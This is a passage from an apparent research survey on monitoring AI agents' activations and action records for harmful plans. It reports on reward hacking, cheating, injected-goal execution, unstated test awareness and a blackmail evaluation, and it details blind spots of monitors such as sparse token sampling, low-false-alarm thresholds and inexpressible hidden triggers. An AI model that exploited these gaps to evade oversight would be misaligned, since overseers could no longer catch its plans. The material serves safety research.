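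The reward-hacking score alone predicted whether the next action would be bad with an AUROC of only 0.565, but it predicted explicit cheating with an AUROC of 0.769. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next tokens and some facts about the situation raised the AUROC for bad actions to 0.667. In the travel program, a probe of this kind might detect a general readiness to cut corners, but whether the program does so at the next step also depends on whether it has the chance.

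### Putting activations into words

All of these probes need a target chosen in advance. A system that described activations in open-ended text could, at least in principle, reveal a plan that nobody had thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a system at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation vector into a short text, and the second estimates the vector from the text alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the text has to carry information about the vector. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

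This training doesn't directly reward the text for being true. The descriptions often include details that aren't in the transcript, which the researchers call confabulation. For a passage about Korean historical records, the reader named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and a claim repeated at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the input, and a false claim about the model's plans would be much harder to catch.

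The researchers tested one description of a plan by editing it. After the first line of the carrot couplet, the reader's text for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes to the rest of the text, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled. The reader's text had therefore described something that influenced the rhyme, but only a few words ahead.

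Another case shows how such descriptions might help establish when an intention formed. The researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the descriptions could have missed an earlier plan.

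The method also picked up suspicions the model never wrote down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and checked whether any description suggested that the model believed it was being tested. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions. On 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5% of the transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But in an evaluation about blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, because the relevant passage was short and the 50 tokens mostly missed it. The method could also miss a plan that shows up at only a few tokens.

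Reading every token would avoid this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. AgencyBench scenarios average a million tokens, so describing every token in one would take about 500 million tokens. The researchers also warn that some information, such as the trigger of a hidden behaviour, may not be expressible in words.

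Sinha tested whether descriptions of this kind can predict an unsafe call, using a publicly released reader for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier trained on the descriptions had an AUROC of 0.570 for commitment, while a probe on the activations themselves had 0.853. With three descriptions per activation instead of one, the classifier reached 0.704. In runs where the user had asked about a yoga class, the descriptions mentioned things that appeared nowhere in the transcript, such as trades. Most of the information the probe used to predict the call was lost when the reader put the activations into words.

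### Judging an unfinished record

A monitor can also read the agent's steps and predict where they are heading. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 written records of five to ten steps each, and half of the records lead to an unethical act. In one, someone arranging to admit favoured PhD candidates publishes the criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses how well applicants fit particular faculty members. Each step looks acceptable by itself. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one, so it has to infer the plan from the preparations.

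| Monitor | F1 on all steps before the unethical one |
|---|---|
| People | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.852 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 |
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.774 |
| Best of three specialised safety models | 0.261 |

Half the records are unethical, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.667, and 0.774 is only a modest improvement on that. GPT-5-mini had an advantage because it had also written the records. The human average leaves out annotators who scored below 0.3. Models usually did worse when they reasoned before answering. Qwen3 30B fell from 0.796 to 0.588, mostly because it evaluated steps one at a time or treated anything that followed a formal procedure as acceptable.

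The probe in this test reads Llama's activations while Llama processes a story about someone else's steps. It therefore measures how well a model can infer a plan from text, which is useful for a monitor but can't show whether the planner's own activations contain the plan.

Warning earlier was harder, but it is not clear by how much. When monitors saw only the first 40% of those steps, Gemma's F1 fell to between 0.17 and 0.34, depending on the subject. *PreAct-Bench* reports conflicting results for the probe. The main text describes it as among the leaders at every length, but the full table lists its F1 at 40% as between 0 and 0.11. If the table is right, the probe was almost useless that early.

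A monitor that scores well can still raise mostly false alarms when bad plans are rare. *PreAct-Bench* gives an example in which 8 of every 100 records are bad and a monitor correctly classifies 90% of the bad records and 90% of the good ones. The monitor flags about seven bad records and nine good ones, so only 44% of its alarms are correct. The 8% comes from studies of malicious requests by users, and harmful plans by agents may be much rarer. If one run in a thousand were bad, fewer than 1% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

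### How false alarms build up over a run

Even a low error rate adds up over a long run, as in the earlier example of 90 steps. If a monitor wrongly fires on a share p of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366, or about 63%.

The errors won't be independent, because neighbouring steps share most of their text. According to Gao, the share of harmless runs flagged could be as low as p, if the errors all fall in the same runs, or as high as n × p, if no run has more than one. For 100 steps with a 1% error rate at each step, the range is 1% to 100%. Data on single steps can't narrow this range, so researchers have to measure false alarms on whole runs.

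Limiting false alarms per run means basing the threshold on the highest score in each harmless run. If at most 5% of harmless runs may set off a false alarm and the steps are independent, the false-alarm rate per step can be only about 0.05%. If scores on harmless steps follow a standard normal distribution, the threshold must then rise from 2.33, which gives a 1% false-alarm rate per step, to about 3.28. If a plan raises the average score by 3, the chance of catching it at any one step falls from 75% to 39%.

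A lasting plan can make up for some of that loss. If the plan were readable at ten steps with independent errors, the stricter monitor would catch it at least once 99% of the time, compared with 39% if it were readable only at the step when the agent forms it. How often a plan shows in the activations therefore matters as much as how clearly it shows at its clearest step. The right threshold also depends on the length of the run. A threshold set for 100-step runs would flag about 23% of harmless 500-step runs, again assuming independence.

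Gao requires at least 59 independent harmless cases to set such a threshold with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of harmless runs will cause false alarms. This assumes the threshold is the highest score among those cases. If more than 5% of future harmless runs would exceed it, the chance that 59 runs in a row stayed below it is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A 1% limit on false alarms would take 299 cases. Steps from the same run don't count as separate cases, and neither do repeated attempts at the same task.

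Each of the six checks in Ruan and colleagues' system could stop a run that would have succeeded. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs through, together they let through 98% when they stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds jointly and measured the result on whole runs. In the best setting, with a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish, this saved 60.2% of the tokens, compared with 40.1% for the best single check.

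Even a carefully set threshold can produce too many false alarms when the tasks change. On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds that should have kept false alarms below 10%. On new tasks, the activation monitor fired on 18.7% of the cases with harmless attempts, and the text monitor on 20.0%. If the two sets of tasks had been alike, a false alarm rate at least as high as the activation monitor's would have occurred about 0.2% of the time.

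A monitor can also have a high AUROC and still miss harmful cases when few false alarms are allowed. Another of Gao's activation monitors ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an injected goal. This can happen because AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of a harmful case with a harmless one, whereas at a low false-alarm rate the monitor catches only harmful cases that score above nearly all the harmless ones. Detection at low false-alarm rates can even improve while AUROC falls. When Gao trained a refusal-predicting monitor specifically for low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for 10% false alarms it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms.

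In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao's monitor predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.874. But setting a threshold requires at least 29 independent harmless cases, even for a 10% limit on false alarms, and the test had only 23. Gao's rule in such cases was to set no threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms.
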